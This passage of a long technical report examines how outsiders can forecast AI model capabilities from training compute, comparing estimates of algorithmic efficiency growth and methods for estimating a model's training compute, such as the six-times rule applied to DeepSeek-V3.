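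The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both groups of models followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same change reversed which training collection looked better. An apparent efficiency gain can thus come from the choice of text used to measure the loss.

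Lourie and colleagues also found that results could change between studies of the same task. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, gave an irregular curve in one study and a smooth one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. One study found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. The 39 per cent figure therefore describes one set of experiments, and better measurement might raise it.

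*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model raises its probability for the correct answer from 20 to 30 per cent, while its probability for one wrong answer rises from 25 to 35 per cent. The loss on the correct answer falls, but the model still chooses the wrong one. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

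*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have similar capabilities even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer, as long as they were trained on the same data. If much recent progress has come from better data, as Epoch AI suspects in its essay, then loss predicts scores least reliably for the efficiency innovations that forecasters most want to detect.

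Even within one training run, the choice of curve can greatly affect a forecast's accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated ARC Challenge accuracy from earlier to later stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Predictions from the loss had a typical error of 13 percentage points with an exponential curve and 7 with an S-shaped one, while the paper's own proxy measure had an error of 2. The ranking was reversed on ARC Easy, a simpler set of questions, where the error was only about 0.1 points for the exponential curve and 5 for the proxy. A forecaster who picks the best-fitting method after seeing the result will therefore underestimate how uncertain the forecast was.

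The same paper describes more successful recent work, which fitted accuracy directly to training compute using a law with only two constants. This worked as long as the developer kept the same recipe and the models scored above chance. Combining many tests into a capability index should also average out some irregularities in individual tasks, but not a shift that affects many tasks at once.

### What a developer and an outsider can know

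OpenAI and Meta could make their forecasts because they had trained small models with the methods they planned to use on the large ones. An outsider usually has only a model's published scores and a rough estimate of its compute. The GPT-4 report did not disclose GPT-4's compute, and its charts give every model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so an outsider could see that OpenAI's curve had predicted GPT-4's performance but could not place another company's model on it.

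Developers and outsiders are also surprised by different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer finds in small runs that a new method makes training four times as efficient, while outsiders expect only a twofold improvement. If the large model then performs exactly as the small runs predicted, the developer is not surprised, but outsiders see twice the efficiency they expected. The developer had the same surprise months earlier, when the small runs finished. A developer's successful forecast therefore shows that its methods scaled as planned, but is little evidence of whether outsiders could have predicted the result.

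Developers can still be wrong about how well a method will scale. Towards the end of training, Meta gave its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model additional training on the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This raised its score on the validation questions by 24 per cent, but the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. A forecast based on the small model alone would have overestimated the gain for the large one.

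Outsiders also have trouble comparing losses between models. For example, each token in Llama 3's vocabulary covers about 3.9 characters of English, compared with 3.2 for Llama 2. Predicting a longer token is a different task, so the two models' losses per token are not comparable. Outsiders therefore usually relate compute directly to benchmark scores.

Owen (2024) did this with publicly available models from several families. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites his work for the claims that benchmark scores follow a roughly S-shaped curve as compute increases and that forecasts are especially difficult before models reach the steep part. When every model still scores near zero, the data show little about when scores will start to rise.

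A single line drawn through different model families does not account for differences in how efficiently companies turn compute into capability, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pointed out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected results for 77 models from 21 families and found that a single underlying score explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation across standard benchmarks. Within each family, that score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the height and slope of the line differed between families.

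"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" predicts a model's performance on difficult tasks from its results on simpler benchmarks instead of from its compute. The paper fits its curves to 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B and tests them on 30 that used more. On tasks that earlier researchers had called unpredictable, this method was much more accurate than predicting from compute. The paper also included predictions for future models when it was published in May 2024. By September, the researchers had tested these on 20 new releases, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results.

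This is strong evidence that capabilities rise together in a regular way, but an outsider cannot use it to predict how capable a model will be from its compute alone. Ruan and colleagues' method accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks, but it needed GPT-4's scores on other benchmarks, which already reflect both the model's compute and its efficiency.

An outsider who uses a trend line based on compute still has to decide which models to compare with. A line through the average model makes a leading developer's release look surprising because that developer is usually better than average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead fits a curve near the top of the observed scores at each level of compute, which it calls a capability boundary. This curve is a more suitable comparison for a leading model, but it depends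 on which models researchers have evaluated. According to the paper, the true boundary could be higher if a model family with better methods is under-represented.

### Last year's methods and the usual improvement

A line through existing models describes the methods that produced them. To turn it into an expectation for a model released a year later, the forecaster has to decide what to assume about progress in the meantime. In the notation of the earlier equation, there are two possible baselines:

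with last year's methods: y = a + b(log C + log E₀)

with methods improving at the usual rate: y = a + b(log C + log E₀ + gt)

E₀ is the efficiency of last year's methods, g is the usual yearly increase in log E, and t is the number of years since then. A model's departure from the first baseline measures its total gain from new methods and data. The forecaster already expected some improvement, so only a departure from the second baseline is an efficiency surprise. Anyone who compares each new model with an old scaling curve will therefore find an apparent surprise almost every year. A model that lands exactly on the old curve is a disappointment, because its developer has gained nothing from a year of research.

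The baseline depends on which model family's slope is used. Using the slope from Meta's Llama 2 family, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that leading models gained 0.26 units a year at fixed compute. Using the flatter Llama 3.1 slope, the estimate is 0.40. For scale, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. The table uses these estimates to calculate the expected gain over a leading model from the year before.

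| Compute relative to last year's model | Last year's methods: Llama 2 slope | Last year's methods: Llama 3.1 slope | Usual improvement: Llama 2 slope | Usual improvement: Llama 3.1 slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 5 times | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 50 times | 0.78 | 0.47 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

Suppose a new model uses five times as much compute and gains 0.60 units. Depending on the slope, that is 0.28 or 0.41 units more than last year's methods would have achieved with the same compute, but at most 0.02 units more than methods improving at the usual rate would have achieved. The developer's methods improved about as much as the forecaster should have expected, so the larger lead over last year's methods is not evidence of a breakthrough.

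The middle row also shows that the second baseline hardly depends on the slope when compute grows about fivefold in a year. The flatter slope attributes less progress to compute and more to methods, and these differences nearly cancel because both versions of the baseline describe the same past record. They no longer cancel when compute departs from its usual growth. The predictions differ by 0.17 units at 50 times the compute and by 0.14 units at unchanged compute. The expectation is therefore least certain after a large compute surprise, when a forecaster most needs it.

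### How large a residual must be

A residual, the difference between the actual score and the expected one, counts as a surprise only if it is larger than the ordinary error of the prediction. For an outsider, uncertainty about the usual rate of improvement is a major source of that error. With the Llama 2 slope, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly gain at fixed compute runs from 0.05 to 0.47 units, or roughly 0.2 either side of the midpoint. A difference of 0.2 units is equivalent to about a threefold difference in compute at the average slope across Meta's families, and to more than four months of progress at the pace of the leading models.

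If the developer has not disclosed its compute, the interval is wider. Suppose the outside estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which adds an error of about 0.18 units. If the two errors are independent, the combined margin is about 0.27 units. An outsider could then confidently call a residual an efficiency surprise only if it exceeded the equivalent of a fivefold difference in compute. The threshold should be higher still, because this margin leaves out testing error and the normal variation between models trained at the same time.

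The ARC Challenge errors of 7 and 13 percentage points indicate how far off a forecast for a single benchmark can be. They came from one model whose later training stages closely resembled its earlier ones, so an outsider comparing different companies' models has little reason to expect smaller errors on a similar test. A developer with good small runs can forecast much more accurately, at least for the loss, though neither the GPT-4 report nor the Llama 3 paper gives a prediction interval for these forecasts.

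A run of several releases provides better evidence than one, but it can also mislead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows that a straight line fitted to the leading models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived. Applied to the whole record, the paper's method for detecting accelerations found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024. However, the same method falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time, on average, in simulated data that contained none. The trend line also used only release dates, so even a real acceleration would not by itself be evidence of an efficiency surprise.

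## Measuring capability per unit of compute

A forecaster who assumes that methods will improve at the usual rate needs an estimate of that rate. Researchers usually give it as the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. Their central estimates range from under 2 to nearly 60, and the uncertainty ranges are wider still. On an index where a tenfold gain in effective compute adds 10 points, a factor of 3 adds about 5 points a year and a factor of 30 adds about 15, so whether a new model looks surprising can depend on which estimate the forecaster uses.

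### The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

The more direct method is to fix a score, find the model that first reached it, and look for later models that reached it with less compute. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers in 2020, using AlexNet's accuracy as the fixed score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

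Estimates for language models are much higher. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI lists a 2025 analysis by Scher, which fitted such lines at many capability levels and found that the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year. An average giving more weight to levels with more data was nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

These rates of catch-up measure how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower knows that the result is possible and can train on a leading model's outputs, and because the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute the leader used on that model.

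Removing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 lowers the weighted average only from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16, so the high figures do not depend mainly on these two models. Both were early to reach their capability levels, so some of the lines begin with them. Critics argued that their developers had made up for inefficient methods with large amounts of compute, which would make an ordinary model that matched them soon afterwards look like a large gain in efficiency.

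A more serious problem is that few models determine each line. At one capability level, the fitted fall in compute was 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's essay traces an even more extreme figure to a single pair of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month compounds to about 240 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. Errors in the compute estimates don't average out either, because underestimating a model's compute makes it more likely to set the record.

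### Regression on compute and date

The alternative is to predict capability from compute and release date by fitting one equation to many models. The date term measures how much capability rose at constant compute, and dividing it by the slope on compute converts that rise into an equivalent increase in compute. This method uses every model, not only the record holders, but its estimate will be wrong if the equation has the wrong form.

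Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models is the standard example. It found that efficiency grew by a factor of about 3 a year, which compounds to roughly 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The 95 per cent interval for the yearly factor now runs from 1.5 to 64. The study's equation treated all developers as equally efficient at any given date, which is plainly false. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this objection potentially devastating. Parker Whitfill showed that the assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

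*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to avoid some of this confusion by taking the slope on compute from Meta's Llama families, as described earlier, and applying it to every other model. With the average slope, the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year among the most capable models and about 9-fold a year among the most efficient models of their time, whatever their capability. The two groups differ because the most capable model at a given time may owe its lead to greater compute.

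| Estimate | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | Cheapest model | 1.7 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Regression | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Regression | 3 to 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Two-step regression | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| The same paper, cross-check | Cheapest model | 10 | 2 to 400 |
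| Scher | Cheapest model | 16 | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's own judgement, 2026 | All of the evidence | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are statistical intervals, some show the spread between model families or capability levels, and Scher's and Ho's are personal judgements. The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Ho's figure of 10 includes the later training that turns the model into a useful assistant or a reasoning model, though he notes that developers publish too little about their spending on that stage to support a reliable trend.

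Some insiders use an even broader definition. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about 4-fold a year, and he included better use of the hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, explains how this can lead to double counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 per cent of their theoretical speed. It then buys more chips, and the rate falls to 40 per cent because the larger number is harder to connect. Clever programming brings it back to 60 per cent. The company's engineers may count this as a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider sees a larger training run at an unchanged 60 per cent and has already counted the gain as compute. E should exclude this gain because it measures capability per operation.

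The recorded pace of progress limits how fast efficiency can have grown for leading models. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year. By Cunningham and colleagues' slope, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, so effective compute must have grown about 8.6-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, as it did for notable models in the period that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers, only a factor of about 2 is left for efficiency. A slope of 10 points would leave a factor of about 6. A factor of 10 therefore requires either an even flatter slope or slower growth in compute. Ho believes that training compute has grown little in the past year while capabilities kept improving. A forecaster who adopts his estimate should also adopt that belief, because combining 10-fold efficiency growth with the old growth in compute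 would predict faster progress than anyone has observed.

### Dividing the progress of 809 models

Mertens and colleagues went further than a single date term. They fitted this equation to the 809 models described earlier:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 log C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of y/(1 − y), where y is the MMLU-Pro score adjusted for guessing. The three effects are the shared progress, developer's advantage and model-specific remainder introduced earlier. An effect of d corresponds to a compute factor of 10^(d/0.79).

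The period effect gives the 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency between the year to September 2023 and the nine months to March 2025. That is about 3.5-fold a year between the midpoints of those periods, close to the older estimates. But the effect was already 0.70 in the middle period and was 0.69 in the last, so the regression shows no further shared progress after mid-2024. The estimated gain also depends heavily on which models the analyst includes. For the 122 models from ten major developers, the coefficients imply a gain of only 2.2-fold, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. Splitting those models by compute gives a gain of about 1.7-fold for the lower-compute half and about 50-fold for the higher-compute half.

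Differences between developers are large. Relative to small developers, Microsoft gets about 60 times as much from its compute and DeepSeek 2.3 times. The data are least informative about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies whose private methods interest forecasters most. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but its standard error is nearly as large as the effect, and the same is true for Anthropic and xAI.

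Models from the same developer also vary widely in how efficiently they use compute. After adjusting for release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics problems, the spread was 186-fold. Specialisation probably explains some of this, since a model tuned for another purpose will look inefficient on a test of general knowledge. Even so, one release is weak evidence of how good its developer's methods have become.

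#### How much of the frontier is compute?

The paper's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. It explains 77 per cent of the performance level of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 per cent of the level of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. As noted earlier, compute accounts for more than 100 per cent of the improvement between the two models.

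That result depends on the choice of endpoints. Compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in the roughly 19 months between the two models. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth mentioned above, it would have grown about tenfold. The gap is so large partly because Llama 2 70B was not really at the frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, four months earlier. With the same coefficients, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, and progress in shared methods adds 0.69, so the two would have contributed about equally over a more typical 19 months.

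The published model effect of −1.3 for GPT-4.5 is the difference between its effect and Llama 2 70B's, and most of it comes from Llama 2 70B. Mertens and colleagues' coefficients predict log-odds of about −1.7 for Llama 2 70B, but its actual score corresponds to −0.8, which is 0.9 better than expected for a Meta model of its size. For GPT-4.5 they predict about 2.2, and the actual value is 1.7. This shortfall of about 0.5 means that GPT-4.5 used its compute about a quarter as efficiently as the equation predicts for OpenAI. The shortfall disappears if the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is four times too high.

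An error of that size is quite possible. For 16 models, including most of the large proprietary ones, Mertens and colleagues took uncertain estimates of parameters and training data from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When they repeated the analysis without those models, they still found compute to be the main source of frontier progress.

The check is weaker than it appears. It replaces GPT-4.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the best late model and puts that model's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP. Multiplying six by parameters and tokens gives this figure if all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters are counted. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Counting those gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, roughly an eighteenth as much. With the slope unchanged, this correction reduces compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5 in log-odds, little more than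 a quarter of the 1.8 difference between the early and late models' scores. (The published table gives the total improvement as 2.5, although its parts add up to 1.2.) The same overcount may also help explain why DeepSeek's developer effect is so low.

Another result from Mertens and colleagues shows why tracking the model that needs the least compute gives higher estimates than regression. The least compute with which a major developer reached a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, compared with a shared gain of 7.5-fold in the same data. Shared progress accounted for slightly less than half of the 50-fold fall. Most of the rest came from the difference between Google's developer effect and Nvidia's, and so reflects the change of developer more than the passage of time. When the researchers included smaller developers, the fall was 8,000-fold.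 With more models to choose from, the one that needs the least compute is likely to be more exceptional.

The analysis leaves out reasoning models because it has no measure of the compute they use while answering. When the ten with available data are included, frontier progress depends less on training compute, though training compute is still the largest factor. The 80 to 90 per cent figure therefore describes the period before reasoning models came to lead the frontier, and is a poor guide to the releases of 2025 and 2026.

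### Methods that help more at larger scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which it began to replace in 2017. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time, keeping a running summary, whereas a transformer uses information from all the earlier tokens directly when it processes each one.

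The researchers trained both designs on the same web text, at sizes up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters, separately for each design. They then fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute, after subtracting 1.9, which they treated as the loss no model can remove. Ten times as much compute cut the remaining loss by about 19 per cent for the transformer and 14 per cent for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

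Most other innovations behaved differently. The researchers built a "retro" transformer without four refinements that came into use after 2017, and its loss fell almost as steeply as the modern version's. When they tested individual changes, most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a combined saving of 21.7-fold, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate progress.

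The paper identifies one other innovation whose value grows with scale. In 2020, OpenAI used an influential scaling law to recommend putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. The innovation was Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 Chinchilla work, which corrected this recommendation. The old and new recommendations work about equally well at the scale of the original experiments, but the disadvantage of following the old one grows with compute.

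Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the curves give a gain of 352-fold from the transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else, or about 3,360-fold combined. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two scale-dependent innovations, account for 88 per cent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Better data, improved tokenizers or errors in the extrapolation might explain the remaining gap to Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

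In the earlier version of the paper that Epoch AI's essay discusses, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent while keeping the fitted losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The two innovations still made up most of the gain in every variation. The evidence that the gain depends on scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

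Scale dependence makes extra compute look like better algorithms. On the fitted curves, a developer who trains a transformer with ten times as much compute, and changes nothing else, gets an improvement that would have taken about 24 times as much compute with an LSTM. An analyst who uses the LSTM as the reference method records this as a tenfold increase in compute and a 2.4-fold gain in efficiency. If the index adds 10 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, the model gains 13.9 points, and the analyst attributes 10 of them to compute and 3.9 to efficiency.

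The same thing happens in a long record of releases. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical in which developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then change nothing until 2025 except to use more compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as a result, a regression on release dates will show tenfold algorithmic progress over seven years in which nobody improved an algorithm. The usual efficiency growth in such a record then comes partly from the usual growth in spending, and it would slow if spending slowed.

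Using a more recent reference method reduces the problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers. To estimate what a developer's new methods contributed, a forecaster should therefore compare them with a curve fitted to models that used last year's methods.

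It remains unclear whether recent innovations are scale-dependent. When Mertens and colleagues let the slope on compute change between periods, it rose by a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.77 and then to 0.80. The change is not statistically significant, but that does not prove that scale no longer matters, because the margin of error is wide enough to include an increase as large as the one from the LSTM to the transformer.

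### The residual and the data inside it

The Solow residual, mentioned earlier as a counterpart to the efficiency remainder, comes from a calculation that the economist Robert Solow introduced in the 1950s:

growth in productivity = growth in output − α × growth in capital − (1 − α) × growth in labour

Here α is the weight on capital. Efficiency growth in AI follows from the same kind of subtraction:

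growth in log E = (growth in score ÷ b) − growth in log C

If workers become better educated but the statistics count only their hours, the improvement appears in the Solow residual as technical progress. Training data raises the same problem, since log C reflects the number of operations a developer performed but not the quality of the text. Scale dependence also has a counterpart in economics, where some technical progress arrives only inside new machines and disappears when firms stop investing. Under standard assumptions, economists can get α from capital's share of national income, but AI researchers have no such independent measure of the slope b and have to infer it from a few families of models.

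In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho suspects that most efficiency gains come from better data, partly because the total gain is so large. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a factor of that size, but the change in training data might. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed text aimed at the tasks they want models to perform, much of it generated by other models, and they spend billions of dollars a year on data. Microsoft's large developer effect fits this explanation, because the company trained its Phi models largely on this kind of processed text.

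In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2. By early 2026 Andrej Karpathy's open-source project nanochat could train a model to match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about a 600th of the cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6 to this drop, better learning methods 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. Only the learning methods and the data raise capability per operation. Together they give a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7 a year, and data accounts for more than half of it on a logarithmic scale. These factors, especially the 8 for data, are guesses by a writer who claims no experience training language models. The low total is still informative because it comes from a small model, and so includes little of the gain that depends on scale.

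Direct measurements suggest a smaller role for data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large comparison in which one carefully filtered collection of web text was about ten times as efficient as older ones, but most of the older collections were within a factor of 3 of one another. Ho adds that some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still found very fast progress, which those outputs cannot explain. The LSTM and transformer experiments don't measure the effect of data, because every model in them was trained on the same text.

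The source of the gain affects what a forecaster should expect next. Gains from better data could continue if growth in compute slowed, because a developer can improve its data without a larger training run, whereas gains that depend on scale would fade. But data written for particular tasks may raise benchmark scores more than general ability, in which case part of the apparent efficiency surprise would come from the choice of tests. Such data also costs money. If a forecaster expected a developer to spend heavily on chips and it spent heavily on experts and data instead, the forecaster will record an efficiency surprise that came from an investment decision.

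Developers could narrow the range of estimates by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, for which outside estimates are uncertain. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed internal measurements of its models' progress for the first time, according to the German technology magazine t3n (2026). The losses in its *Perplexity and Intelligence*, given earlier, can be compared across models because they were measured on the same texts. They do not measure efficiency, because the fall from one model to the next could have come from much more compute or from much better methods. To separate the two, an outsider would also need each model's training compute and the slope of the scaling curve on those texts.

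## Estimating training compute after a release

When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, outsiders have to estimate it. On an index where a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, an estimate that is a third of the true figure makes nearly 5 points of surprise about compute look like surprise about capability per unit of compute. The table lists the estimation methods from most to least reliable for dividing a forecast error, and gives their typical errors in points on that index.

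| Method | What the analyst needs | Typical error | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own total | The figure and what it includes | Up to about 30 per cent | About 1 |
| Parameters and tokens | Active parameters and training tokens | Up to about 25 per cent if both are public | About 1 |
| Chips and time | Number and type of chips, hours, number format, utilisation | About 30 per cent if only utilisation is unknown | About 1 |
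| Training cost | Dollars spent, price of a chip-hour, and chip speed and utilisation | A factor of 3 | About 5 |
| Price or serving speed | The hardware and profit margin behind the service, and the training tokens | Not established, probably a factor of 10 or more | 10 or more |
| Benchmark scores | Scores of other models whose compute is known | A factor of 2.2 on average, sometimes 5 | 3 to 7 |

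Benchmark scores rank last as a way to estimate training compute, even though their average error is modest, because the error depends on the model's efficiency, which the analyst is trying to measure.

### Counting operations

Epoch AI keeps a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Only the entry for Inflection-2 uses a total that the developer announced. Even published totals need checking. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for discovering scaling laws, grades the compute figures in its datasets as reported, derived under documented assumptions, proxies, or unavailable. In one dataset, a column labelled as FLOP contained each model's parameter count.

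The next best method is the six-times rule used earlier, 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only the parameters active for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, explains that running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Epoch AI prefers this method to counting chip-hours because it doesn't require guessing how fully the chips were used.

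The rule ignores some operations, mainly those that relate each token to the earlier ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives operation counts per token for four models, assuming texts of 4,096 tokens. The counts range from 9 per cent below the rule's estimate, for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, to 23 per cent above it, for DeepSeek-V2. Errors of that size hardly matter for a forecast. A wrong parameter or token count matters much more, as in the eighteenfold overcount of DeepSeek-V3 described earlier.

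### DeepSeek-V3 calculated two ways

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to allow a comparison of two methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

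Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 9.59 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that time gives 343 trillion operations per second per chip. The H800's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the implied utilisation is about 35 per cent.

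That utilisation is within the 30 to 50 per cent that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs, but below the 38.9 per cent that Zhao and colleagues measured. The difference comes from the number of operations per token: the six-times rule gives 222 billion for DeepSeek-V3, whereas Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion. Their count raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the implied utilisation to 39 per cent, which matches their measurement.

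Zhao and colleagues also give a utilisation of 43.7 per cent for the same training run at the same speed. For this figure, they count every possible pairing of tokens in a text, although a language model only needs to relate each token to earlier ones. Multiplying the chip-hours by this figure would give 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who borrows a utilisation figure therefore needs to know which operations it includes.

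The number format can cause a larger error. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is about twice its 16-bit peak. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak would get 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.3 times the result of the six-times rule. With the 16-bit peak, Epoch AI's typical utilisation range gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which includes the right answer.

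The agreement between the two methods shows that DeepSeek's published figures are consistent with each other, but it does not independently verify them. The 2.664 million GPU-hours are exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 that the technical report gives per trillion tokens, which suggests that DeepSeek multiplied a steady rate by the number of tokens. If the token count were wrong, both estimates would be wrong.

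Hardware estimates are less reliable when the developer leaves out more details. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one chip. The MedBERT paper does not report the number format or whether training used the chip's fastest circuits. Those two details alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Compute estimates based on GPU-hours can be implausible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an estimate of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for an unnamed model with 1 billion parameters, based on 370,000 GPU-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent. Under the six-times rule, a model of that size would need 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. The largest training set among the Commission's other examples has 36 trillion. Either the chips ran far below 50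 per cent utilisation, or the GPU-hours included other work, such as running a larger model to help train the small one.

### Cost, price and serving speed

If only the training cost is known, an analyst can divide it by the price of a chip-hour and then apply the hardware formula. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, using Scaleway's cloud prices, and obtained 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, and it estimated between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

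The cost figure must also cover the same work as the compute estimate. DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, so dividing it by $2 returns the GPU-hours. It excludes earlier research and experiments. An analyst who assumed a price of $4 would estimate half the compute, and one who used the company's whole research budget would estimate far too much.

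The price of using a model and how fast it produces text are weaker evidence. A model with more active parameters is usually slower and more expensive to run, so both offer clues about its size. But speed also depends on the hardware. Zhao and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek-V3 could produce at most about 67 tokens a second on chips linked by one network, and about 1,200 on chips with much faster links. An outsider who didn't know the hardware could therefore badly misjudge the model's size. Profit margins and discounts further distort prices.

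Even an accurate parameter count would not show how long the developer trained the model. The Commission's examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and another with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. The second is less than a sixth of the size of the first but took 1.7 times as much compute to train.

### Why imputed compute cannot reveal an efficiency surprise

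When none of this information is available, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. According to its guide, for each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

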